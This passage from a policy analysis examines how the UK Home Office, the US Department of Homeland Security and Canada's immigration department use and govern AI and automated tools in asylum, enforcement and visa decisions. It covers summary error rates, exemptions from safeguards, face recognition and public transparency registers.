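The complaint relies on Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which generally prohibited solely automated decisions, as the EU version does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive rule. Organisations may now make such decisions if they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

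Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act names no other factor, but it lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful. The government can therefore change the details of a test that applies to the Home Office, though Parliament must approve the regulations.

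An IPIC caseworker would pass this test by reading the file and feeling free to disagree, but not by clicking through a list. The manuals permit both, so judging IPIC requires evidence of what caseworkers do, such as how long they spend on each case and how often they reject its recommendations. The GPS tool is a clearer case because its harm score set a minimum period on the tag. Privacy International argues that both tools would breach the old and new rules, partly because they use sensitive data.

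The Home Office's best defence is that an IPIC recommendation is not a significant decision, since a later decision-maker orders the detention or removal. The EU court's SCHUFA ruling supports the opposite conclusion, because it treated a credit score as a decision when the lender relied heavily on it. British courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it.

### The asylum tools in the pilot

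The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript of an asylum interview into a short document for the caseworker. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about official country guidance. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group. All asylum caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

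The Home Office published an evaluation of its pilots in April 2025. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. But 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, and 5 per cent were not confident in the accuracy of the policy search.

Technical specialists had checked every summary before a caseworker used it, according to a passage of the evaluation quoted by the campaign group Foxglove. They removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or missing information. The time saving and confidence figures therefore come from work with summaries that had passed this check, and even then nearly a quarter of users had doubts. Since the rollout, caseworkers have received almost all summaries unchecked, so they should need more time to catch errors, or will miss more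 of them.

Ministers also maintain that the tools do not replace reading the evidence, and a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* states that caseworkers must read all of it before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That may be slightly too strict, because someone who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. But saving a third of the time this way, without missing anything, would be remarkable. The Home Office could test whether caseworkers who use summaries miss more by asking caseworkers with and without a summary about details that appear only in the transcript.

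The benefits are not yet visible in the asylum system as a whole. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain these changes, so the figures don't show that the tools slowed the system down.

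### What the checks found after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live use. At the first review, 139 passed and 45 failed; the published figures do not account for the other 19. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

| | Pilot | After the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
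| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting an overview, or a score of 2 or below for factual consistency |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after the second |

Electronic Immigration Network quotes Open Rights Group's conclusion that the new rates are "significantly higher" than the pilot's. The comparison is weak because the two checks applied different tests. The specialists now score each summary on five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether it leaves out the most important facts from the interview. But Illingworth found that a summary cannot fail for low relevance alone. One that omits the decisive fact fails only if the reviewer also considers it useless as an overview or factually inconsistent. The new test may therefore be more lenient on omissions than the old one.

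The reviewers may also disagree with each other. If all 45 failed summaries went to the second review, at least 15 passed it.

The Home Office also has not explained how it chose the 203. If the specialists looked for suspicious cases, 22 per cent is too high, and if they chose short, simple interviews, it is too low. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 17 and 28 per cent at the first review, or between 11 and 20 per cent counting only the 30 that failed the second.

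The claim that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of summaries is also an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. It compares the 203 checked summaries with about 70,000 cases, a figure based on an average monthly caseload of 17,515. If the tool produced only 20,000 summaries, the share would be 1 per cent.

A random sample of 203 summaries gives a usable estimate of the overall error rate whether the total is 20,000 or 70,000, so the share sampled matters little for that purpose. But the sample is far too small to show whether the tool does worse with some groups. For example, if one in twenty interviews is in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, the sample would contain about ten of them, and three failures among those ten could easily be chance.

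Reviewing a small sample also protects hardly any individual applicants. If the 22 per cent rate held for 20,000 summaries, 4,400 would have failed a review, and nearly all of them would have reached caseworkers unchecked. Caseworkers sent only seven reports in four months to an inbox for bad summaries, according to Illingworth. They may have seen few errors, corrected errors without reporting them, or failed to notice them.

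The Home Office regularly checks asylum decisions, but one question in those checks is whether the caseworker considered all the documents, not whether the summary was right. There is even less control over the policy search. A minister said in August that specialist testing of it had ended, after earlier ministerial answers had said it was continuing.

The Home Office has good reason to want faster casework. Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports a 2025 backlog for initial decisions of 64,426, with 33,595 waiting more than six months. A tool that helped tired caseworkers find the main points might also improve their decisions. The Home Office would have to compare the quality of decisions made with and without the tool to show this, but the rollout checks examine only the summaries.

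### How a summary can shape a decision

A summary affects which facts the caseworker notices and how she understands them, even though it makes no recommendation. Suppose an asylum seeker says in her interview that soldiers held her for "two nights, maybe three, I was unconscious for part of it", and the software shortens this to "detained for two nights". A medical report in the file mentions three nights, so the caseworker, who has read the summary first, sees a contradiction and doubts the whole account. Asylum claims often depend on credibility because few people who flee have documents to prove what happened.

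The caseworker could resolve the doubt by finding the passage in the transcript. The pilot made this harder than necessary because the summaries did not include the location of any statement. Illingworth quotes the evaluation's explanation that the designers left references out on purpose to keep the tool simple. With a page number beside every sentence, the caseworker could check the number of nights in seconds.

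An omission is harder to catch because the summary contains no sentence to check against the transcript. If the summary leaves out the arrest of the applicant's brother, the caseworker will learn of the arrest only by reading the transcript as carefully as she would have without the tool.

Policy search carries a similar risk. A caseworker might ask whether members of a certain minority can live safely in their country's capital. If the official guidance is that they can, except for known political activists, an answer that leaves out the exception could lead to an activist being sent back. Open Rights Group argues that the tool therefore interprets policy rather than just finding it. During the pilot, one caseworker complained that the tool had not given sources.

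These effects are hard to fit into rules that apply only to decisions. A caseworker who reads the summary, weighs the case and writes a reasoned letter is meaningfully involved under the 2025 Act, even if the summary misled her, so the Act's safeguards for automated decisions do not apply. The EU's draft guidelines have a similar gap for summaries that seem neutral.

### What an applicant can contest

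Asylum seekers in Britain can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary. In August 2026 the responsible minister, Anna Turley, wrote that the Home Office does not specifically tell them when it has used AI in considering their claim.

If the Home Office refuses the woman in the example, its letter will probably mention the two nights. Her lawyer can compare the letter with the transcript and point out the error on appeal without knowing that software caused it. In most asylum appeals a tribunal judge considers the facts afresh, so an appeal is a strong remedy for mistakes that appear in the letter. That remedy may become weaker if a new immigration bill passes. In October 2026 Electronic Immigration Network carried a warning by Amnesty UK that the bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions.

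An omitted fact is harder to contest. If the letter doesn't mention the brother's arrest, the lawyer can argue that the caseworker ignored it. But the caseworker may have read about the arrest and thought it unimportant, and the lawyer can't tell which without seeing the summary. An applicant can ask the Home Office for their personal data, which should include the summary, but few will ask for a document they have never heard of. In Open Rights Group's *New report*, the Scottish MP Pete Wishart says that people need to know AI was used before they can challenge what it produced.

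Appeals also correct errors one case at a time. If the tool's summaries regularly presented uncertain dates as firm ones, a hundred tribunals might each blame the same error on a careless caseworker. The Home Office would learn of the pattern only if somebody compared the cases.

In March 2026, three barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded in their *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* that parts of the current practice are probably unlawful. As Electronic Immigration Network summarises the opinion, a caseworker who relies on a faulty summary may overlook important evidence or base a decision on a serious factual error, and both are grounds for overturning a decision under ordinary public law. The barristers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about the AI and give them the material it produced.

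The opinion is advice to a campaigning client, not a ruling. The Home Office can answer that its caseworkers must read the transcript anyway and that nobody expects it to disclose a caseworker's private notes. The comparison with notes is reasonable for one careful official but weaker for a single piece of software that prepares notes on everyone. Sending applicants the summary with the interview record would cost little. Thousands of applicants, who know their own stories best, could then check the summaries for free, although those without a lawyer or good English would need help.

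### An incomplete register and an inspector's doubts

The British government keeps a public register of algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central departments must record tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. In October 2026 the Home Office's only entry was about visitor visas, and IPIC and both asylum tools were missing. The Home Office says work on the asylum tools started before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

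This excuse is weak for tools that went to all caseworkers in July 2025 and April 2026. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered their own summarising tools, as Illingworth points out, so registration is evidently manageable. But the duty to register rests on government policy, not on an Act of Parliament, and a department that ignores it faces no penalty. The British register is more open than the EU's closed section for border systems in that anyone can read it, but it has no entries for these three tools.

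The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) carried out *An inspection of asylum casework* between June and December 2025, which covered the Home Office's plans for making decisions more efficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the inspector has found that one asylum tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". The Home Office replied that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy, and promised to publish updated evaluations.

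The inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while it selects its topics for next year, but has not confirmed an inspection. The inspector could ask for the prompts, the marking forms and an explanation of how the Home Office chose the 203 summaries. It can only make recommendations, so the Home Office could keep using the tools even after a critical report.

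## The US Department of Homeland Security's rules for high-impact AI

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes far more about its AI than Britain's Home Office does. Its online inventory lists more than 200 active uses, including border surveillance towers and a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Federal rules require the department to put safeguards on the uses that most affect people's rights, or end those uses. But DHS itself decides which uses qualify, and nobody outside the government can enforce the rules.

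### Comply or stop

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, set these rules for federal agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including face recognition by law enforcement, tracking people's location, and assessing the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter or stay in the country. National security systems have separate rules.

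An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

- Testing: it tests the system before deployment in a way that reflects real-world results.
- Impact assessment: before deployment, it writes down the purpose, the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments, and an official signs to accept the risk.
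- Monitoring: it keeps looking for faults and harm while the system is in use.
- Training: it trains operators on the specific system.
- Oversight: it provides suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- Appeals: it gives affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Feedback: it lets users and the public comment, where appropriate.

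The signature helps accountability by identifying somebody who knew the risks and went ahead. However, agencies are supposed to place this responsibility at the "lowest appropriate level", so the person who signs may have little say over the budget or the contract. The conditions attached to oversight, appeals and feedback also leave agencies a lot of discretion.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. They then had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that fell short. There are three lawful ways to keep a system running without the full set of safeguards:

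- A waiver: the agency's Chief AI Officer finds in writing that a practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year.
- A pilot: the Chief AI Officer certifies a trial of limited scale and duration. Where possible, people can opt out, and the agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".
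- An exemption: an official documents that a use in one of the presumed categories does not actually meet the definition of high-impact.

The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and exemption, with the reason for it. The 2024 framework for national security systems only required departments to publish the number of waivers.

Much of this comes from M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum, which Vought's memorandum replaced. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that the new memorandum kept the Chief AI Officers, the governance boards and the inventories. It also kept the presumed categories and the choice between complying and stopping. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the new memorandum replaced the separate classes for rights and safety with a single high-impact class.

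The more important change for DHS was the deadline, which the new memorandum set sixteen months later than the old one. The old memorandum required agencies to comply by 1 December 2024, but OMB gave five DHS systems up to a year longer, partly because the department still needed information from suppliers about training data and accuracy.

### How DHS sorted its systems

In January 2026, DHS classed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 fell into a category presumed to be high-impact, but DHS exempted them, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). This last group worried outside experts, but DHS had granted such exemptions before. Its Chief AI Officer under President Biden reported 27 in *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024).

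| | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need the minimum practices | 39 | 51 |
| Uses in a presumed category that DHS exempted | 27 | 46 |
| Exempted uses as a share of both groups | 41% | 47% |

The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure includes ten systems not yet in use and the definitions changed slightly. Still, the share of exemptions rose only a little between two very different administrations. Exemptions matter most in policing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 86 law-enforcement uses in the January inventory, and DHS classed 35 of them as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

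Most exemptions depend on the words "a principal basis". The presumption covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in the fields on Vought's list, so it is weaker than it sounds. According to a footnote, AI can be part of such a decision without being high-impact. Unlike the American test, the EU's similar filter for minor tasks never exempts a system that profiles people.

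Other parts of the memorandum favour a broader reading. The phrase is "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have several. The memorandum also states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". An agency therefore can't exempt a tool merely because an officer looks at its output. The agency has to show that the output has little effect on what happens next.

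Some tools are exempt from this test because they do not count as AI. In 2024 Hysen reviewed the Risk Classification Assessment, a detention tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to researchers, the tool could in effect no longer recommend release. Hysen found that it only applies rules written by humans and left it out of the inventory. M-25-21 still excludes such software, so the department does not have to apply any of the seven practices to one of its most criticised tools. Hysen pointed out that an officer makes each decision, a supervisor approves it, and the department's ordinary privacy and civil-rights policies still apply.

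### Towers that look for people

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that guards the border, uses autonomous surveillance towers made by Anduril, an American defence company. The towers scan the landscape with cameras and other sensors. Software classifies whether an object is a person and alerts border agents, who look at the image and decide whether to send someone.

Hysen exempted the towers because their software only tells a human from a similarly shaped object, and agents review every image alert. The argument is strong for false alarms. If the software mistakes a cactus for a person, the agent can see the cactus on her screen and loses a few seconds, whereas an officer given iBorderCtrl's deception score can't check it directly. Hysen said he would change his mind if the software predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if alerts sent out agents without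 human review. Because of the public interest in the towers, he still ordered CBP to follow the minimum practices by February 2025.

Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the exemption is wrong. Froude points out that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents can reject an alert after reviewing it, but they can't review what the software didn't flag. On this view, the alert is a principal basis for sending a patrol that may arrest someone.

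Froude is right that agents depend on the alerts, and the European Commission's draft guidelines would put such a tower in the high-risk class. Her broader claim, that people cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it, is weaker support for classing the towers as high-impact. Experiments on face matching show such an influence, but telling a person from a cactus is much easier than telling two similar faces apart. The better argument is that DHS had already decided that CBP could follow the minimum practices for the towers. If CBP carried out Hysen's order, formally classing them as high-impact would add little work.

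Human review also does not reduce the towers' effect on privacy. In 2014 a DHS assessment warned that border cameras might film people entering a doctor's office or attending a public rally (The Intercept, 2025). Ten years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the tower programme had met none of six privacy policies.

EFF, a digital-rights organisation, cites GAO figures showing that DHS plans to expand the programme from 830 towers to 2,300 by 2034. According to EFF, CBP also wants to put an Anduril tower 1.5 miles inland in San Clemente, California, where it would overlook most of the city of 62,000 people.

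The "principal basis" test is poorly suited to this kind of harm because it depends on a decision or action that follows from the AI's output, and a resident whom a tower films every morning may never be the subject of any decision. One could argue that following someone with a camera is itself an action that affects privacy, which the memorandum's definition mentions. DHS has instead looked at what agents do after the alert.

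### ELITE and the address on the warrant

ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) is a tool from the data-analysis company Palantir that helps ICE find people to arrest. A language model extracts addresses from records such as criminal histories and warrants, according to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. ICE officers then review the leads, decide which ones they can act on and share those with other offices. DHS exempted the tool because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and officers validate them before acting.

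The department can make a good case for this. M-25-21 covers only the parts of a system that rely on AI, so if ELITE's AI just copies addresses out of messy documents, the rest of the software isn't covered. An officer who doubts an address can check it against the warrant. Copying by hand causes errors too, and a wrong address can send armed officers to the wrong door. A tool that gets more addresses right would make that less likely.

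Other accounts of ELITE describe a more powerful tool. According to EFF's summary of reporting by the technology news site 404 Media, which drew partly on agents' court testimony in Oregon, ELITE maps potential deportation targets and provides a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Some addresses reportedly come from the federal health department. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* says ICE uses the tool to direct operations at whole neighbourhoods, and questions whether a probability score is sufficient legal grounds for an arrest.

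Both accounts could be accurate. The map and the score might run on ordinary formulas, in which case the memorandum would not cover them. But the inventory entry mentions neither, so a reader can't tell whether DHS considered them and found no AI or simply left them out.

Checking the source document also catches only errors the model makes in copying it. Suppose a warrant from 2019 lists a man's address, and he moved out in 2022. The model copies the address correctly, the officer sees that it matches the warrant, and ICE goes to the home of a family who have never heard of him. The minimum practices require testing the tool on real-world results, which would show how often this happens, but nobody has to run that test because DHS exempted ELITE.

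### Is human review a good reason for an exemption?

DHS told the Associated Press in 2024 that it does not use AI outputs "as the sole basis for any law enforcement action or denial of benefits" (Fortune, 2024). This is reassuring about fully automated decisions, but most of the dispute is about tools that play a meaningful part in a decision without being its sole basis.

There are sensible reasons not to class every such tool as high-impact. If lawyers, privacy officers and engineers had to assess every program that reads a document or sorts a list, they would have less time to assess a tool that predicts who will run away, and the assessments could become a formality. An arrest also has to satisfy the Constitution and immigration law, whatever software was involved. DHS generally explains its exemptions in writing, so outsiders can challenge its reasoning in detail.

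The department has not applied its reasoning consistently, though. In 2024 Hysen classed ICE's Hurricane Score, which predicted who would abscond, as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors that informed officers' decisions, even though officers made every decision there too. The Hurricane Score seems to differ from the towers and ELITE in that it assessed people's flight risk, while the other tools find people. That distinction is reasonable for setting priorities, but the memorandum's test is about consequences, and being found can lead to detention just as being judged a flight risk can.

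DHS exempts ELITE from the memorandum's testing, training and monitoring requirements partly because officers review its leads. As a result, the memorandum does not require anyone to check whether that review works. ICE could do so fairly easily by counting how many leads officers discard and rechecking a sample of those they approved.

### Mobile Fortify

DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact. The app runs on an officer's phone. It photographs a person's face or identity document, or scans their fingerprints, and sends the data to CBP. CBP's software searches government records and returns possible matches with biographical details. ICE has used the app since 20 May 2025, according to DHS's inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*.

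CBP has long used face matching at airports and land crossings, but the task is much harder on the street. At an airport gate, the software can compare a passenger with the few hundred people booked on the flight, while an officer on the street has no such list. If the software wrongly matched one in a million pairs of different people, a search among 300 passengers would produce a wrong match about once in 3,300 searches, but a search of ten million records would produce an average of ten wrong matches per search.

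A stricter match setting would reduce these errors but miss more correct matches. Street photographs make this trade-off worse because the light is often poor and the person may be turning away. If someone isn't in the records, any match the app returns is wrong.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported court testimony from Oregon that agents had scanned a detained woman twice and the app had returned two different names, both incorrect. One case is not enough to estimate the error rate, but the conflicting names showed the agents that something was wrong, which a single wrong name would not have done.

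The weight officers give a match is therefore critical. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status, which an officer could prefer to a birth certificate. If officers follow that guidance, human review gives a wrongly matched citizen very little protection. The guidance is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 DHS directive that, as Hysen describes it, prohibited face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement action.

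#### In use before the assessment

When DHS published its inventory in January 2026, ICE had been using the app for eight months. The app's entry still listed testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback as in progress. Under potential impacts, DHS wrote only that the impact assessment would identify them.

M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys high-impact AI, and ICE launched the app 47 days after OMB issued the memorandum. Agencies had a year to comply, which makes sense for systems already running in April 2025, because it was too late to assess them before launch. DHS could cite the same period for the app, but it is a poor excuse because the app was new.

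The app has legitimate benefits. An officer who cannot establish someone's identity on the spot may hold them for hours while colleagues check, and a correct match could end the stop in a minute. DHS also lists victim protection among the app's purposes. The missing assessment was meant to examine whether these benefits outweigh the harm from wrong matches.

Responsibility for the app's accuracy is divided. ICE states in its entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models", which CBP owns and operates. CBP's supplier is the Japanese company NEC. If a wrong match leads to an arrest, the ICE officer can say he relied on CBP's result, and CBP can say it only returned a possible match. Under the memorandum, an agency without access to a model must still test it by other means, such as sending it queries and checking the answers. ICE could have photographed a few hundred volunteers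 on the street and counted how often the app named them correctly.

#### From federal agents to local police

In late 2025 CBP released a related app, Mobile Identify, for local officers who help enforce immigration law, but soon withdrew it from the app store. Techdirt's highly critical commentary *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports that by June 2026 ICE wanted to provide face recognition to thousands of local police officers.

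M-25-21 binds federal agencies, not county sheriffs, but it does cover AI used "on behalf of" a federal agency. That should include a county officer carrying out an immigration check for ICE. It would probably not include the same officer scanning a driver's face for the county's own purposes. Training and monitoring thousands of officers in separate police forces would also be much harder than doing so inside ICE, which had not finished either task for its own staff as of January.

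#### Lawsuits

People who object to a scan have to rely on other law, because the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operations, including face scans on the street. They base their claims on the Constitution and the statute that governs federal agencies' decisions, and they allege that the app has been used for more than 100,000 scans.

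Froude writes that agents have photographed protesters and observers without permission. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records from a Maine lawsuit brought by observers of ICE operations show how ICE's data on a person can feed into CBP's border screening. Someone who watched an arrest in her own town could therefore be questioned at an airport months later by an officer who might not know how her name got into the system.

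### After the April deadline

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. It had filled in most of the missing safeguards for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But the update does not settle whether those safeguards existed on 3 April, or whether DHS paused any system that lacked them. It is also unclear whether ICE completed Mobile Fortify's assessment in time. Several other entries changed in ways that affect which safeguards apply:

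| System | Change | What DHS published about it |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity app for travellers | From high-impact to exempt | No reason; earlier safeguard details deleted |
| Visa database search with face recognition | From high-impact to exempt | Reason: it only works as an advanced search function |
| ICE's licence-plate tool | From deployed to pilot | No reason; safeguard details deleted |
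| ICE's live translation | From pre-deployment to deployed | Supplier, risks and mitigation; in use since June 2025 |
| Airport security's Answer Engine, a screening tool | Raised to high-impact | Safeguards listed, but an appeal "not applicable" |
| ICE's Hurricane Score | Retired | Retirement noted |

The licence-plate tool is the most doubtful case. DHS had said it became operational in September 2025, and all its safeguards were still in progress in January. Calling it a pilot removes the duty to finish them if the trial is small and short. Agents have already used the tool operationally for months. It may meet those conditions if ICE has cut it back, but the inventory does not indicate that it has.

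The unexplained exemption for the travellers' app appears to break the memorandum's rule that agencies publish a reason for each exemption. It also removed information that DHS had already published. Tom Bowman, policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that CBP had "done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

#### The end of the Hurricane Score

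ICE had used the Hurricane Score since February 2019 for people it monitors outside detention, for example by phone app or ankle tag, while their immigration cases continue. According to DHS's *Hurricane Score*, a model trained on closed cases scored each person from 1 to 5 for their risk of absconding. Officers could consider the score, among many other factors, when deciding whether to supervise someone more or less closely.

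The 2024 rules had forced ICE to improve its testing of the score for bias. Hysen's review found that ICE had not tested it sufficiently, nearly six years after its launch. His team then had ICE compare people's scores with whether they absconded, and concluded that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or country of origin. He published no figures, so outsiders could not check the result.

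Even with equal accuracy, the score could still have been a problem because one input was the number of times a person had violated the programme's conditions. Somebody with an ankle tag and weekly appointments has many more chances to commit a violation than somebody who reports once a month, so close supervision could raise a person's score, which could in turn justify close supervision. DHS recorded that law, operational limits or government guidance precluded an appeal, so a person in this position could not challenge the result that way.

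DHS had retired the score by July 2026. A Brookings researcher speculated to FedScoop that it had not helped officers as intended. The memorandum may have contributed to the decision, but the January entry listed most of the required safeguards as complete, so a missed deadline is not the obvious explanation. The score had far better documentation than Mobile Fortify, which ICE deployed with none of its safeguards complete.

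### What a public inventory achieves

The inventory gives outsiders facts they would otherwise need a leak or a lawsuit to get. ICE publicly reported, for example, that it had used a face-search app for eight months without a finished impact assessment. In the UK, Privacy International had to piece together how the Home Office's IPIC tool works from redacted manuals, and the public can't see the EU's register of border systems. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called the 2024 edition, which more than doubled the number of listed uses, a significant achievement.

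Publishing the inventory also makes changes to it visible. FedScoop could report the deleted safeguards because it could compare the January and July versions, and an independent website republishes the entries in searchable form. The day after the January inventory appeared, two senators asked the department's Inspector General to investigate its purchases of surveillance technology, MeriTalk reports.

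But the public usually learns about a system late. 404 Media reported on Mobile Fortify before DHS listed it, and ICE's translation tool was in use for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. The inventory also covers only what DHS calls "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, as quoted in *Glossary*, a page on the independent website.

In February 2026, GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The article adds, however, that the entries give little detail about how well the immigration tools perform. An entry can accurately list testing as in progress or finished without giving an error rate.

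Eight months later, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) are more critical in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluding that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO's finding does not refute this, because it came before the July deletions and because having the required entries is a lower standard than giving a reason for every exemption.

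Outsiders also have to trust that the inventory entries are accurate. In an earlier review, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the systems it listed were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity systems listed at the time was not. According to Biometric Update, the department's Inspector General later warned that without better governance, DHS's AI was more likely to infringe people's safety and rights.

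Several bodies could act on the information in the inventory, but none is required to. OMB can demand records and ask why a system is still running, but it is part of an administration that wants agencies to adopt AI faster. The Inspector General and GAO can investigate and recommend changes. Congress can hold hearings or withhold funding. It requires the inventory by law, but the details of the safeguards are in a memorandum that the White House can rewrite, as it did in 2025.

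The inventory may be most useful in court, where judges can stop a practice that violates the Constitution or a statute. A plaintiff who challenges a face scan can cite ICE's own entry to show that the agency had not finished testing, had no fail-safe and offered no appeal. This makes it harder for the government to argue that its safeguards protected her, though it does not prove that the scan was illegal.

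Modest changes would make the inventory more useful, even without a right to sue. DHS could publish error rates and the share of outputs that officers reject, at least for tools where this would not help anyone evade them. It could keep deleted entries visible, with a dated explanation. It could also include the dates on which an agency suspended and resumed each system, so that readers could see whether DHS had switched anything off on 3 April.

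## Canada's automated-decision directive applied to visas

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to fill in a scored questionnaire, and the score determines which safeguards a system needs. American agencies, by contrast, judge for themselves whether an AI output counts as a principal basis for a decision. The Canadian government wrote the directive for administrative decisions of every kind, and it applies to systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) applies it to software that sorts visitor-visa applications, but has yet to complete an assessment of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool its officers use to process applications in bulk.

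### A score that sets the safeguards

The directive covers more kinds of software than the American rules or the EU AI Act. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies when a system assists or replaces an official's judgement at any point in a decision about a client. It applies whether or not the software is AI, and even when an official makes the final decision. Clients can be foreigners living abroad, so a visa applicant in Lagos, who may be unable to invoke the EU Act's right to an explanation, is covered in the same way as a Canadian.

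The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points gets 15 per cent off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. Under the directive's 2023 text, the main duties at each level are:

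| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with every refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
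| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The deduction for safeguards can lower a system's level. A system with 96 risk points scores 57 per cent, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 safeguard points, the score falls to 48 per cent, which is Level II, and the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but consultation and good data protection cannot replace an official who can overrule the software.

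Departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a department that has never examined a risk can score lower than one that has examined it and found a problem.

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to improve transparency, testing and monitoring and to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* reports. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out draft amendments that would require departments to record complaints and every case in which a human overrides the system, use these records to find faults, and tell refused clients how officials used the system's output.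 The four levels remain and still determine the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement.

### How the visitor-visa triage works

IRCC started with a pilot for online applications from China in 2018, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes separate systems for China and India by 2020. In January 2022, IRCC announced that it would extend the triage to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

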